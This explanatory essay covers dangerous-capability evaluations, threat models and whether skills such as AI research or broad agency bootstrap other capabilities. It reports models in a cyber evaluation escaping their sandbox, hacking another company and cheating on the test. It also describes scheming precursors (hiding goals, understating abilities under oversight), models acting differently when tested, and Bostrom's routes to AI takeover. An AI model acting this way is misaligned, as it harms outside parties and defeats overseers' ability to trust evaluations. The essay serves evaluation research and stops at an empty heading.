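# Which AI capabilities lead to other capabilities, and whether dangerous-capability evaluations should target them

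## What dangerous-capability evaluations test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. AI developers run these tests on new models before release and sometimes during training. Government institutes and independent firms also run them. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with which safeguards.

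Some of the abilities under test also matter because they help a system, or the people using it, gain other abilities. Skill at AI research can produce a better model, and skill at hacking can bring in computers and money. Evaluators can therefore test for harmful acts or for the abilities that lead to more abilities. That choice depends on how the systems work, how a test runs and how much its result can establish.

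### From language model to agent

Most of the systems tested begin as language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text and adjusts the weights until the network predicts that text well. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, holds a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant.

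Post-training makes the model useful. The developer may train the model further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs and penalises unsuccessful ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests, so developers can give a model a great deal of practice without human judges. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress to post-training and to the extra computing power that models now use to work out an answer. An evaluation result therefore applies only to one version of a model under one set of conditions, so Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for new checks when a post-training run ends.

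A model alone only returns text, images or sound. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software around it that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. For example, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the error message, and the model writes a corrected command. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt over many uncertain steps and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

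### How an evaluation runs

Suppose testers want to know whether an agent could break into a company's network. They cannot test it on a real company's network, so they build a practice one with a few machines and some planted flaws, and ask the agent to fetch a secret file from the innermost machine. Scoring is easy because the agent either returns the file's contents or does not, and the testers can give partial credit for each machine it reaches on the way.

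The harder part is elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools or training. A capable model can score low because of a poor prompt or a missing tool, when a more patient attacker would have gotten better results. Google tries to give the model suitable scaffolding and computing power, so that the test covers the systems other people are likely to build with it. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests during post-training. A model that refuses may still be able to do the task, so developers may test a version without the safeguards. Someone may still find a better scaffold later, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

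Testers also repeat the task, because the same model can succeed and fail on identical instructions. If a model succeeds in a single attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in ten will therefore succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. The 65% figure is the relevant one when an attacker can retry unnoticed, but if the first failure would expose the attacker, the relevant figure is 10%. Attempts are seldom fully independent, though. If the model lacks the skill for one step, it may fail there every time, and more attempts then help less than the formula suggests.

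Developers use the scores to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of capability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) points out that the tests often require far less capability than the thresholds. A model that cannot answer exam questions about pathogens is very unlikely to be able to coach an amateur through producing one, but a model that answers them all may still be a poor coach. Low scores on easy tests are therefore more informative than high ones. OpenAI accordingly runs cheap, scalable tests first, and has set in advance the scores that may indicate that a model has reached a threshold. It then weighs the results together with other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour and expensive outside evaluations, and makes an overall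 judgement. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level, which should give warning before a model reaches it.

Developers often have to make decisions while uncertain about what a model can do. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI's rules require safeguards for a model with critical capabilities even during development.

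Such rules constrain a developer only to the extent that it follows them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve developers' policies and finds that nine set conditions for holding back a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Developers can also change their rules. Anthropic at first committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability, but it substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes.

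### Capability, propensity and harm

A capability is what a system can do when someone makes a serious attempt to get it to. A propensity is its tendency to do that thing in ordinary use, including when nobody has asked. Song and colleagues treat the two as separate things to measure because a hazard can depend on both. For example, an obedient model that is very good at hacking is dangerous if a criminal uses it, while a disobedient model that can't hack usually causes only minor trouble.

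CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes an incident in July 2026 that involved both capabilities and propensities. During an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, the models being tested escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The evaluation was meant to measure how well the models could attack software. A score for that skill would not have revealed their propensity to use it against an outside company to get the answers.

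Propensity matters less when a human attacker misuses a model, because the attacker supplies the intention. The main questions are then what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Propensity matters much more when the concern is that humans could lose control of the system itself, and Google lists it among the factors it weighs before deploying a model with advanced research skills. But propensity is hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well in real use.

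A written test also does not directly show how much real-world harm a model could cause. CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington) cites two results from biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a trial where 153 participants did laboratory work, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed the multistage task. Writing a protocol is one of several steps, and the later ones require materials and practical skill. The laboratory result does not rule out that the models gave some help, and it does not cover the stronger models released since.

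Test scores often overstate what a system can do, because test tasks are tidier than real work, but they can also understate what a determined user would get out of it. Song and colleagues concluded in 2025 that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

### Threat models

Evaluators connect a score to a harm with a threat model, which states how an AI capability could lead to a particular harm through particular actors and steps. Election persuasion is a convenient example because one can describe it in full without helping anyone do it.

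In Karnofsky's version, the capability is changing people's votes through conversation at a much lower cost per vote than television advertising or canvassing. The actor might be a wealthy group that wants to swing a close election. As an invented example, suppose the group has to overturn a margin of 100,000 votes. It needs about 50,000 voters to switch from one candidate to the other, since each switch closes the gap by two. If ordinary campaigning costs $200 per switch, the total is $10 million. If conversations with an AI system cost $20 per switch, the total is $1 million, which many more groups can afford. The group then needs access to the model. When Karnofsky wrote, both OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited political persuasion in their usage policies, so the advantage might have gone to whoever was willing to break the rules or steal the model's weights. The group also needs voters to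 talk to. CSIS stresses that although AI can produce propaganda in any quantity, political influence still requires an audience and a presence on the platforms that audience uses. Finally, the changed opinions have to last until polling day and outweigh the other side's efforts. The resulting harm is an election decided by money or theft, and a public that no longer trusts the result.

The path can fail at any of these steps, and a test usually covers only one. For example, Karnofsky proposes recruiting volunteers, randomly assigning them to conventional or AI-based persuasion, and comparing how they say they will vote. This would measure the cost of changing a voter's mind fairly well, but it would not show whether the group could find 50,000 strangers willing to chat.

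A threat model also has to account for how people would respond to the threat. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud. After the first wave of AI-assisted scams, banks would probably spend more on detection, perhaps using the same AI, and could shrink the problem before losses grew very large. He therefore looked for threats that would stay severe despite countermeasures, with a substantial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $10 billion, or a smaller but real likelihood of one costing more than $100 billion. He acknowledges that these are judgement calls.

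Developers derive their thresholds from paths of this kind. Google identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and sets each critical level at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. The actor's starting point also matters. A state laboratory already has staff, equipment and materials that a lone novice lacks, so advice that is decisive for the novice may be useless to the laboratory. OpenAI accordingly defines one of its biological thresholds by the help a model gives novices beyond the tools available in 2021.

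### The four usual domains

Karnofsky found in 2024 that nearly all efforts to define thresholds or build evaluations fell into four domains. The first is chemical and biological weapons, which many developers widen to include radiological and nuclear ones. The usual concern is that a model could give a novice the help of an expert adviser, or help experts make something worse than any existing chemical or biological agent. The second is cyber operations, where OpenAI's tiers range from technical help with known attack methods to a system that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems with no human involved. The third is persuasion, which covers large-scale manipulation, as in the election example. The fourth is autonomy, which covers ways AI systems could build up resources without human involvement and usually includes the ability to do AI research.

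Developers do not give the four equal weight. OpenAI tracked all of them in its first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023. By April 2025, the framework covered biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but no longer persuasion. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, includes manipulation again, but OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing before release. Of the twelve company policies METR reviewed, only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's list persuasion or manipulation as a threat, while six list AI research or self-improvement.

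The list mixes harms with general abilities. Weapons, cyberattacks and mass manipulation are harms or close to it, so anyone who reads the result of such a test knows what to worry about. Autonomy is a general ability, and it is on the list because of what it might lead to. An agent that completes a month of research unaided does no harm by doing so, and most of its users want it to do this. Google calls skill at machine-learning research a "cross-cutting risk factor", meaning that it could raise the danger along several paths, and Karnofsky values tests of this skill partly as a sign of general problem-solving ability.

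The two sorts also overlap. Song and colleagues list hacking and persuasion among the capabilities an AI system could use to undermine human control, along with AI research and the ability to earn or seize money and computing power. Hacking can be the harm a test is meant to detect, or an agent can use it to get the computers it needs for something else.

Evaluators cannot test everything. A trial of laboratory work needs recruits, equipment and supervision, and a realistic test of AI research can take months and a large computing budget. Evaluators can run more of the cheaper tests, but these measure something far removed from the harm itself. The costs also recur with every new model. An evaluator with limited money therefore has to decide how much to spend on testing directly for weapons assistance, cyberattacks and manipulation, and how much on testing the abilities that might lead to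 all of them.

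## What it means for one capability to bootstrap another

The idea that a few abilities could lead to all the others predates today's language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on AI systems far more capable than people. He wrote that an early system might be excellent at programming and mathematics but have little social sense. If it were good enough at AI research, it could design the social skills it lacked and add them to itself. Bostrom describes such skills as within the system's "indirect reach", meaning that it can't use them yet but can build something that can.

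He listed six "superpowers" that would matter most to a system trying to gain control. Intelligence amplification is skill at AI research, which a system could use to improve itself. Strategizing means planning for distant goals and overcoming intelligent opponents. Social manipulation could win human supporters, or persuade the people guarding a system to let it out. Hacking could let a system steal money and computers. Technology research could produce weapons or surveillance systems, and economic productivity could earn money to buy hardware, services and influence. Several of these skills could help a system gain intelligence amplification. For example, a system that was good at strategy but had no skill at AI research might arrange for human researchers to improve it.

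According to *Superintelligence 8*, a November 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. He was also unsure whether a system could have only some of the six superpowers for long, because building any one of them might require solving most of the problems of AI. In that case, all six would arrive at about the same time, and it would hardly matter which leads to which.

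In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Ernest Davis (2014) objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom's argument starts from human history, in which a slight mental advantage over other animals led to farming, factories and space flight. Davis replied that brains had grown far more before humans appeared, with no such effect. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison, since an elephant's brain is far bigger than a mouse's, yet elephants do not rule over mice. He also objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity, and he thought that speed proved little, because a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can still do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long.

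The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, replied in February 2015. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* argues that a faster system would gain time. A system that thought a million times faster than a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, although an experiment that needed a new particle accelerator would still have to wait for someone to build it. The reply also borrows a version of the argument from the philosopher David Chalmers that avoids the word "intelligence". In this version, if systems good at programming can create systems that are better at it, and other reasoning abilities improve along with programming, then those abilities will grow too. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, later argued that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Whether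 those assumptions hold depends on the feedback loop in AI research.

Davis's elephant is a good argument against expecting more intelligence to bring more of everything. It is a weaker argument against a claim about one skill and one result, such as that an AI that gets better at programming can build a tool it previously lacked. MIRI lists as an open question whether the abilities people care about would keep up with programming or lag far behind it. The answer could differ between persuasion and chemistry, so a definition that applies to one pair of capabilities at a time is useful.

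### A causal definition

Take a system that lacks capability *B*, and give it a fixed budget of time, money and computing power. Capability *A* bootstraps *B* for that system and budget if granting *A*, with all else fixed, raises the chance that the system comes to have *B*. In symbols:

P(*B* | do(*A*)) > P(*B* | do(not *A*))

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means that someone sets *A*, as an experimenter would, instead of just observing which systems have it. Suppose an agent that cannot program has a 5% chance of being able to classify telescope images after a month's work, and the same agent with programming skill has a 60% chance. Programming then bootstraps image classification for this agent, with an effect of 55 percentage points. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*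 (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea for capabilities inside a model. In that paper, an arrow from *A* to *B* means that changing *A* can change *B*. The definition here also covers effects that pass through the outside world, such as buying a computer.

"All else fixed" applies to the moment when the agent is given *A*. Its bank balance may change afterwards if it uses *A* to earn money, because earning money is one way *A* can lead to *B*. But the intentions of the agent or its user have to stay the same. If only the agent with *A* tries to gain *B*, the comparison measures effort as well as ability.

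*B* also has to be missing just after the grant and appear later. Otherwise the ability to play chess would count as bootstrapping the ability to play chess endgames, which is already part of it.

The system also needs a boundary. For most threat models, it should include the model, its scaffold, and any tools, successor models or helpers the model can direct. If only the weights counted, a model that wrote itself a useful program would have gained nothing, because its weights would be unchanged. The budget matters because, with unlimited time and money, a system with almost any skill that earns a dollar a day could eventually buy almost anything. Since most capabilities come in degrees, the useful question is usually what happens if *A* rises somewhat above its present level, and Bostrom's superpowers are too far above that level to help answer it.

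### Making, acquiring and learning

*A* can lead to *B* in three ways. One is making, where the system uses *A* to build a model or tool that has *B*. Bostrom gives an ambitious example, in which an AI that is skilled at AI research designs its own social skills. In a more ordinary case, an agent that cannot keep track of 10,000 invoices itself writes a database program that can. Making works only if the system can tell which capability it lacks and check whether the new model or tool provides it.

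Another is acquiring, in which the system uses *A* to obtain money, computers or people that supply *B*. An agent that knows no Finnish can earn money by writing software and pay a translator. The agent still doesn't know Finnish, and it loses the translator's ability if the translator leaves. But someone who receives a letter in good Finnish may not care who wrote it. Acquiring depends heavily on circumstances, since a system that is excellent at hacking obtains nothing if its machine has no network connection.

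The third is learning, where training on *A* improves *B*. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) use a working definition in which an arrow runs from *A* to *B* if a model trained on a mixture of the two needs no more data to reach a given standard at *B* than a model trained on *B* alone. The interesting cases are those where it needs less. They trained one model only on writing questions in Spanish, and another on equal parts of that task, writing questions in English, and answering questions in each language. The second model was trained on only a quarter as many examples of Spanish question-writing, yet its prediction error on that task was 4.1% lower.

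How often one skill helps another depends on what counts as a skill. When Chen and colleagues treated each source in a collection of legal texts as a separate skill, only 3.9% of the possible arrows from one skill to another existed. When they sorted a set of general instructions by type, 97.4% did. For task categories in a third dataset, the figure was 42.7%. An evaluator has no reason to single out one skill if nearly every skill helps nearly every other, or if almost none do.

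These models, with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, were very small by current standards, and later experiments measure transfer in larger ones. The experiment also doesn't fully match the causal definition, because Chen and colleagues varied the training data and did not directly grant a skill. Training on English questions may help a model write Spanish ones because it has learned to write questions in English, or because both datasets use the same layout. The difference may not matter to a developer who wants a better model. It matters more to an evaluator, who has to decide what a high score on one skill in the finished model implies about other skills.

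### Precursors

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, define a precursor as a "but for" skill, a simpler skill without which a more advanced one is impossible. This is stricter than the way people often use the word, for any capability that comes before a dangerous one. They took the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers draw event trees to trace how an accident could unfold. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs to be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, good hand-eye coordination and knowledge of how locks work. At a more basic level, the thief has to be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

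To give early warning of a dangerous capability, Pistillo and Stix want developers to arrange its precursors along a gradient that leads to it, and to tell government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests find a precursor. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. At the low end of the gradient, the system can reason about itself and achieve goals. Next, it can reason about oversight and about how people can affect it. Further along, it can work out that it is less likely to achieve its goals if someone discovers them. Then it can hide its goals and understate its abilities, first under weak oversight and later under strong oversight. The order is partly logical, because a system cannot see a need to undermine its overseers unless it understands that they can affect it. Pistillo and Stix offer the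 list only as an illustration, and expect a fuller version to be a network with many connections.

In the notation above, if *A* is a precursor of *B*, then P(*B* | do(not *A*)) is zero. Whether *A* also bootstraps *B* depends on whether P(*B* | do(*A*)) is above zero, which it may not be. For example, a simple model with fixed weights and no tools, money or further training must be able to read to do any written task. Reading is therefore a precursor of every capability that a written test could find in it. But if the model gained only the ability to read, it still could not program or plan and would have no means of learning to, so reading would bootstrap none of these capabilities.

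A skill can also bootstrap another without being its precursor. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues taught a small model to add three-digit numbers, treating each digit of the answer as a skill. The model learned the ones digit in 32% fewer training steps when it also practised the tens digit, even though the tens digit isn't needed to work out the ones digit.

Strict precursors are rarer than they look, because a task can often be done in more than one way. A thief who cannot pick locks might bribe a guard. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) describes two ways of modelling this, both from the testing of human students. An "AND" model assumes that a student needs every listed skill to answer a question, while an "OR" model assumes that any one of them is enough. If picking the lock and bribing the guard are alternatives, neither is a "but for" skill, and a thief who fails a lock-picking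 test may still get in. It is easier to argue that basic skills like seeing or holding tools are necessary, but so many harmless tasks need those skills that finding them gives little warning.

Company lists of precursors, several of which Pistillo and Stix collected in 2024, tend to mix the two relations. OpenAI's list for autonomy included self-improvement, the acquisition of resources, and an understanding of programming, which an agent that operates on computers plausibly needs. Self-improvement is not obviously necessary for autonomy, because a system could work for months without supervision and never improve itself. The better reason to watch for self-improvement is that it could produce capabilities the system does not yet have.

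### Indicators and common causes

Two capabilities can also rise together when neither leads to the other. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracks the order in which models reach fixed levels of accuracy on simple tasks during pretraining. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The order was much the same for all of them, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, where 1 would mean an identical order. Models usually learned tasks that test single skills before tasks that combine those skills.

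If skill *A* reliably appears a little before *B*, then a model that has just gained *A* will probably gain *B* soon, so *A* is a useful indicator of *B*. But the order alone does not show that *A* produced *B*. Even if every skill improved steadily and independently during training, models would still reach a passing score on easier tasks first. Blocking *A* would then not delay *B*, much as stopping a child from crawling might not stop it from walking.

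A common cause can produce the same pattern. A developer who trains a larger model on more text will probably get one that is better at law, chemistry and writing jokes. Someone comparing the old and new models might conclude that legal skill leads to chemical skill, when the larger size and extra text improved both. This is a serious problem for any argument from benchmark scores, which tend to rise together.

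Jin and colleagues compared models that descend from the same base model, which removes much of the effect of pretraining. Using the scores of more than 1,500 models on six public benchmarks, they estimated a chain in which general problem-solving affects instruction-following, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning. This result depends on statistical assumptions, including that capabilities affect each other linearly and that the same capabilities affect the same others whichever base model is used. The researchers did not themselves train models to have one capability and lack another.

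The link from instruction-following to mathematics also shows how hard it is to know what has improved. Jin and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may help it with mathematics because good solutions need precise formatting and orderly steps. But if a benchmark marks a correct answer wrong because of its layout, a model that learns the layout will score higher without getting any better at mathematics.

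An experiment could separate these possibilities more directly. The experimenter would start with two copies of one model, train the first on *A*, and train the second for just as long on something unrelated. Both copies would then get the same tools, budget and instruction to gain *B*. If the copy with *A* succeeds more often over many attempts, that is good evidence that *A* bootstraps *B* for that model. The second copy controls for effects of training that have nothing to do with *A*, such as greater persistence. The hard part is adding only *A*, since no known training method reliably adds one skill without changing the model in other ways.

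### Some hard cases

Reading did not bootstrap any other capability in the model with no tools or training. But it could lead to many others in an agent that has a library and can act on what it reads. For example, an agent that can follow a manual can learn to operate a program it has never seen. Every leading model already reads well, so a test of basic reading would not distinguish between them, and reading slightly better would probably add little to what any of them could go on to do.

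Whether one skill is necessary for another can depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. A model on its own may need arithmetic for accounting, engineering and many other skills, but an agent with a calculator does not need to multiply unaided. Improving its unaided arithmetic would barely raise its chances of gaining other skills, though practising arithmetic during training might still help with them.

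Long memory, meaning keeping information and using it over weeks of work, is more promising. One participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion asked whether people owed their success to general intelligence or to something more specific that let them store and pass on what they knew. Davis, however, included the size of memory among the quantities whose relation to intelligence nobody understood. Memory probably helps little unless the agent can judge what is worth keeping. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 2% chance of mastering an unfamiliar program in a week. With long memory alone the chance is 3%, because the agent stores its mistakes along with its successes. With the ability to recognise its mistakes, but no long memory, it is 10%. With both it is 50%. Adding long memory therefore raises the chance by one percentage point for an agent that can't recognise its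 mistakes, and by 40 for an agent that can. An evaluator could not tell from a test of memory alone which of the two agents they were testing.

Coding is the simplest example of one capability leading to others. A system that programs well can make tools it lacked and sell software to pay for things it cannot make, and training on code may improve its other skills. The effect may depend on which coding skill improves. An agent that gets better at laying out web pages may gain nothing else, while one that learns to find faults in its own tools might gain a lot. The size of these effects in current systems has to be measured, and it may differ for each of the three routes.

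A specialised protein-design tool is harder to classify. Suppose it takes a description of a protein's intended shape and returns a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it. The tool doesn't make plans, so it doesn't bootstrap other capabilities by itself. In a laboratory, however, the system also includes the staff and equipment, and the staff may use the tool's designs to develop new drugs or research methods. Bostrom considered an extreme version, a program so good at designing molecules that its users could progress from existing biotechnology to far more advanced manufacturing. But he noted that to be useful at that level, the program might have to interpret vague requests, predict how its designs would behave outside a simulation and find a way to obtain the materials, and it would then no longer be narrow. The modest version can still be dangerous, because a skilled person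 might use it to design a toxin even if the tool never gained another ability.

### Broad agency

Tools, money and memory are most useful to a system that can keep working towards a goal. Broad agency is the ability to pursue varied goals through long tasks in many domains with little human help. A chess program lacks it because it has only one goal. A chatbot that answers almost any question, but only in a single reply, does not carry out long tasks. An agent that works well for a day on software but fails at everything else is too narrow, and one that needs human help every ten minutes is not independent enough. These are all matters of degree, so it makes more sense to ask how much broad agency a system has than whether it has any.

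No single benchmark score could settle that. Jo and Wilson argue that a score is never a direct measurement of a capability, because inferring a capability from a score requires a theory of what the capability consists of. If broad agency requires all of planning, memory, tool use and noticing one's own mistakes (an "AND" model), then an agent can have a high average score and still be too weak in one of them to have broad agency. An agent that scores 95% on three of these and 10% on the fourth averages about 74%, but may be unable to finish any long task.

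Short tasks are also a poor guide to long ones because errors accumulate. If a job has 100 steps, each succeeds independently with probability 0.99, and any failure ruins the job, the agent finishes about 37% of the time. At 0.95 per step, it finishes about 0.6% of the time. Real agents can often notice a mistake and go back, which greatly changes these figures, so testers need to find out how well an agent recovers. For example, they could withdraw a tool or change a password halfway through the task and watch what the agent does.

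Good evidence of broad agency would therefore come from long tasks in unrelated domains. Testers might ask one agent to repair an unfamiliar database, organise a conference and run a small online shop for a month. They would choose the tasks after the developer had finished the system, and use the same model and scaffold for all of them, because a scaffold built for one job may contain much of the skill that job needs. They would also count how often a person stepped in. Jo and Wilson note that AI models are sensitive to superficial changes in wording, so the testers should repeat each task with differently worded instructions. If an agent did well only on the kinds of work its developer had trained it for, that would be weaker evidence of broad agency.

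An agent with broad agency can pursue many kinds of goals, including gaining a new capability. To do so, it can write a tool, hire a specialist or collect data to train another model, depending on which is cheapest. That makes broad agency the most general candidate for a bootstrapping capability, but its role is easy to overstate. If the domains an agent can already act in include persuasion, persuasion is part of its broad agency rather than a capability bootstrapped by it. A fair test has to start with a task the agent has tried and failed to do, then check whether the agent can do it by the time the budget runs out.

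## AI research as a source of new capabilities

An agent that is good at AI research might be able to train a model that is good at chemistry, law or persuasion, without being good at them itself. This is the most far-reaching way one capability could lead to others. In 2026, outside evaluators had a chance to look for this effect inside an AI company.

Karnofsky proposed a threshold for AI research capability in 2024. A system crosses it if it can do all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company, or the equivalent, at a similar total cost. A system also crosses the threshold if it makes AI progress dramatically faster than in 2022–2024, by any mechanism. Karnofsky discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, who is Anthropic's president.

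### Three reasons for testing research skill

Karnofsky gives three reasons for testing research skill. The first is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In 2024, the leading research teams probably had no more than a few hundred people each. If an AI could replace a top researcher, a company might run enough copies to match hundreds of thousands of extra staff. Progress could then become so fast that AI systems were far better than people at hacking, persuasion and weapons design before anyone had prepared. The second reason is that rapidly changing training methods could produce systems with dangerous goals of their own. The third is that a company or country a few months ahead could end up with vastly more capable AI than everyone else.

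Skill at AI research may also be an early sign of research skill in other fields, such as robotics and surveillance. Karnofsky expects it to come first because developers are especially keen to train their models for it, AI experiments give fast results, and the work rarely requires physical presence. He thinks it may make sense to prioritize testing for AI research skill even if the feedback loop turns out not to be a risk.

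Finally, research projects show how well AI systems solve problems in general. A long project has many steps, requires some creativity and involves unexpected problems, and several systems may have to coordinate. Systems that can complete such projects might also be able to complete other large projects, including harmful ones.

AI research is a bootstrapping capability only through the feedback loop. Without the loop, skill at AI research is an indicator of other capabilities, since a model could become good at chemistry research without its AI research skill contributing. A high score is a reason to worry about how the developer uses the model internally if there is a loop, and a reason to test chemistry if the score is an early sign of chemistry skill.

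AI research skill is a weaker indicator if it appears early because developers train for it heavily. A high score may then reflect that training more than general ability, and the same model could be mediocre at research in fields where it has had less practice.

### A simple model of the feedback loop

Let *S* be the quality of a company's AI software, meaning how much capability the company gets from a given amount of computing power. Let *E* be all the research effort it has put in so far, and suppose that

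*S* = *E*^*r*

The exponent *r* measures how strongly software quality responds to total research effort. Doubling that effort multiplies software quality by about 2.3 if *r* is 1.2, and by about 1.6 if *r* is 0.7. If AI does all the research, so that the company's monthly research effort is proportional to *S*, better software provides more research effort, which further improves the software.

To double *S*, the company has to multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so the company accumulates effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, a factor of about 0.89 for *r* = 1.2 and 1.35 for *r* = 0.7.

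If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about four months when *r* is 1.2 and more than 14 years when *r* is 0.7. AI improves AI in both cases, but progress speeds up only when *r* is above 1. If *r* stayed above 1 forever, the model would predict infinitely good software after a finite time. Real progress would reach some limit first, so *r* would eventually have to fall. In this model, Thorstad's complaint about poorly supported assumptions becomes a question of whether *r* is above 1 and how long it stays there.

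Past progress is an imperfect guide to *r*. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses training methods that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger run 4 times as efficient. If a company invents such a method and then builds bigger computers, its software will improve, but some of the gain comes from the computers. If the computers stopped growing, research alone would produce less than past progress suggests.

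Davidson agrees that this counts against a loop driven by software alone, but he thinks the effect is small. Its size depends on how companies measure their progress, and he guesses that they start a new measurement every few months, before their computing power has grown much. He wants AI companies to publish the data that would let outsiders check. Until they do, an estimate of *r* for a leading company depends partly on guesses about how it measures progress.

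### Computing power for experiments

The model above leaves out the computing power that every AI researcher needs to test ideas. An idea for a better training method is of little use until someone has tried it. If a company had ten times as many researchers and the same computers, most of the researchers would be waiting to run their experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour is the work of both people and AI, and compute is the computing power for experiments. He takes the exponents from a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

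With the same exponents in the feedback loop and a fixed number of computers, each doubling of software quality doubles AI labour but raises research effort only by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort as the last and takes about 1.22 times as long, so the loop now slows down instead of speeding up. Doublings would get shorter only if *r* were above about 1.8.

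A company can buy more computers, though it may have to wait for the chips to be made. Better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method halves it, the same computers can run twice as many experiments, and the loop regains some of its strength. This helps less if researchers have to test their ideas on ever larger models, as they would for methods whose benefits appear only at large scale.

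### How evaluators measure research skill

The most obvious way to test an agent's ability to do AI research is to give it tasks from a researcher's ordinary work, such as finding out why a training run fails or making a program faster. Karnofsky names MLAgentBench, MLE-bench and RE-bench as early collections of such tasks. Realistic research tasks are slow and expensive, so test designers tend to choose short ones with a clear score, which leave out much of the work of deciding what to study.

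The conditions of a test can also change the result. The research group Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI capability accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, did not. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible explanation, according to Epoch AI, is that developers had not been training models to work under such tight limits. Researchers at AI companies don't usually work under them either, so the lack of acceleration may be weak evidence about research in practice.

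In a more realistic test, the agent trains another model. Testers might give it a small base model, a few chips and a deadline, then examine the model it produces. If that model can do something the agent couldn't, the testers have seen one capability produce another. But few testers can afford a full-sized training run. An agent that discovers Davidson's imaginary method would get credit for the 1.1 and none for the 4, while a trick that works only on small models would earn too much credit. Testers also have to make sure that the agent has not simply trained its model on the exam questions. (An agent can improve itself much more cheaply by rewriting its own scaffold, but that leaves the model as it was.)

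Surveys of staff cover real research, including the parts that are hard to test, but people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and their answers are easy to misread. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explained that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic found its AI tools and a fourfold speedup of its technical staff without AI equally useful, even if the speedup applied to everything they did, including meetings and thinking. He considered that very unlikely. A programmer may well write a particular piece of code four times as fast, but that is only part of the job, and some of the code may be for extras that nobody would have bothered with before.

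Evaluators can also measure how fast a company's models are improving. Karnofsky recommends this because AI might speed up research without having the same skills as a human researcher, and a test based on human jobs could miss that speedup. This measure gives less warning than a test of the model itself, because the pace has to rise before anyone can see it. It also doesn't show whether AI is the cause, since a company may be improving its models faster because it has hired people, bought computers or had a good idea.

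### Anthropic's threshold and its risk reports

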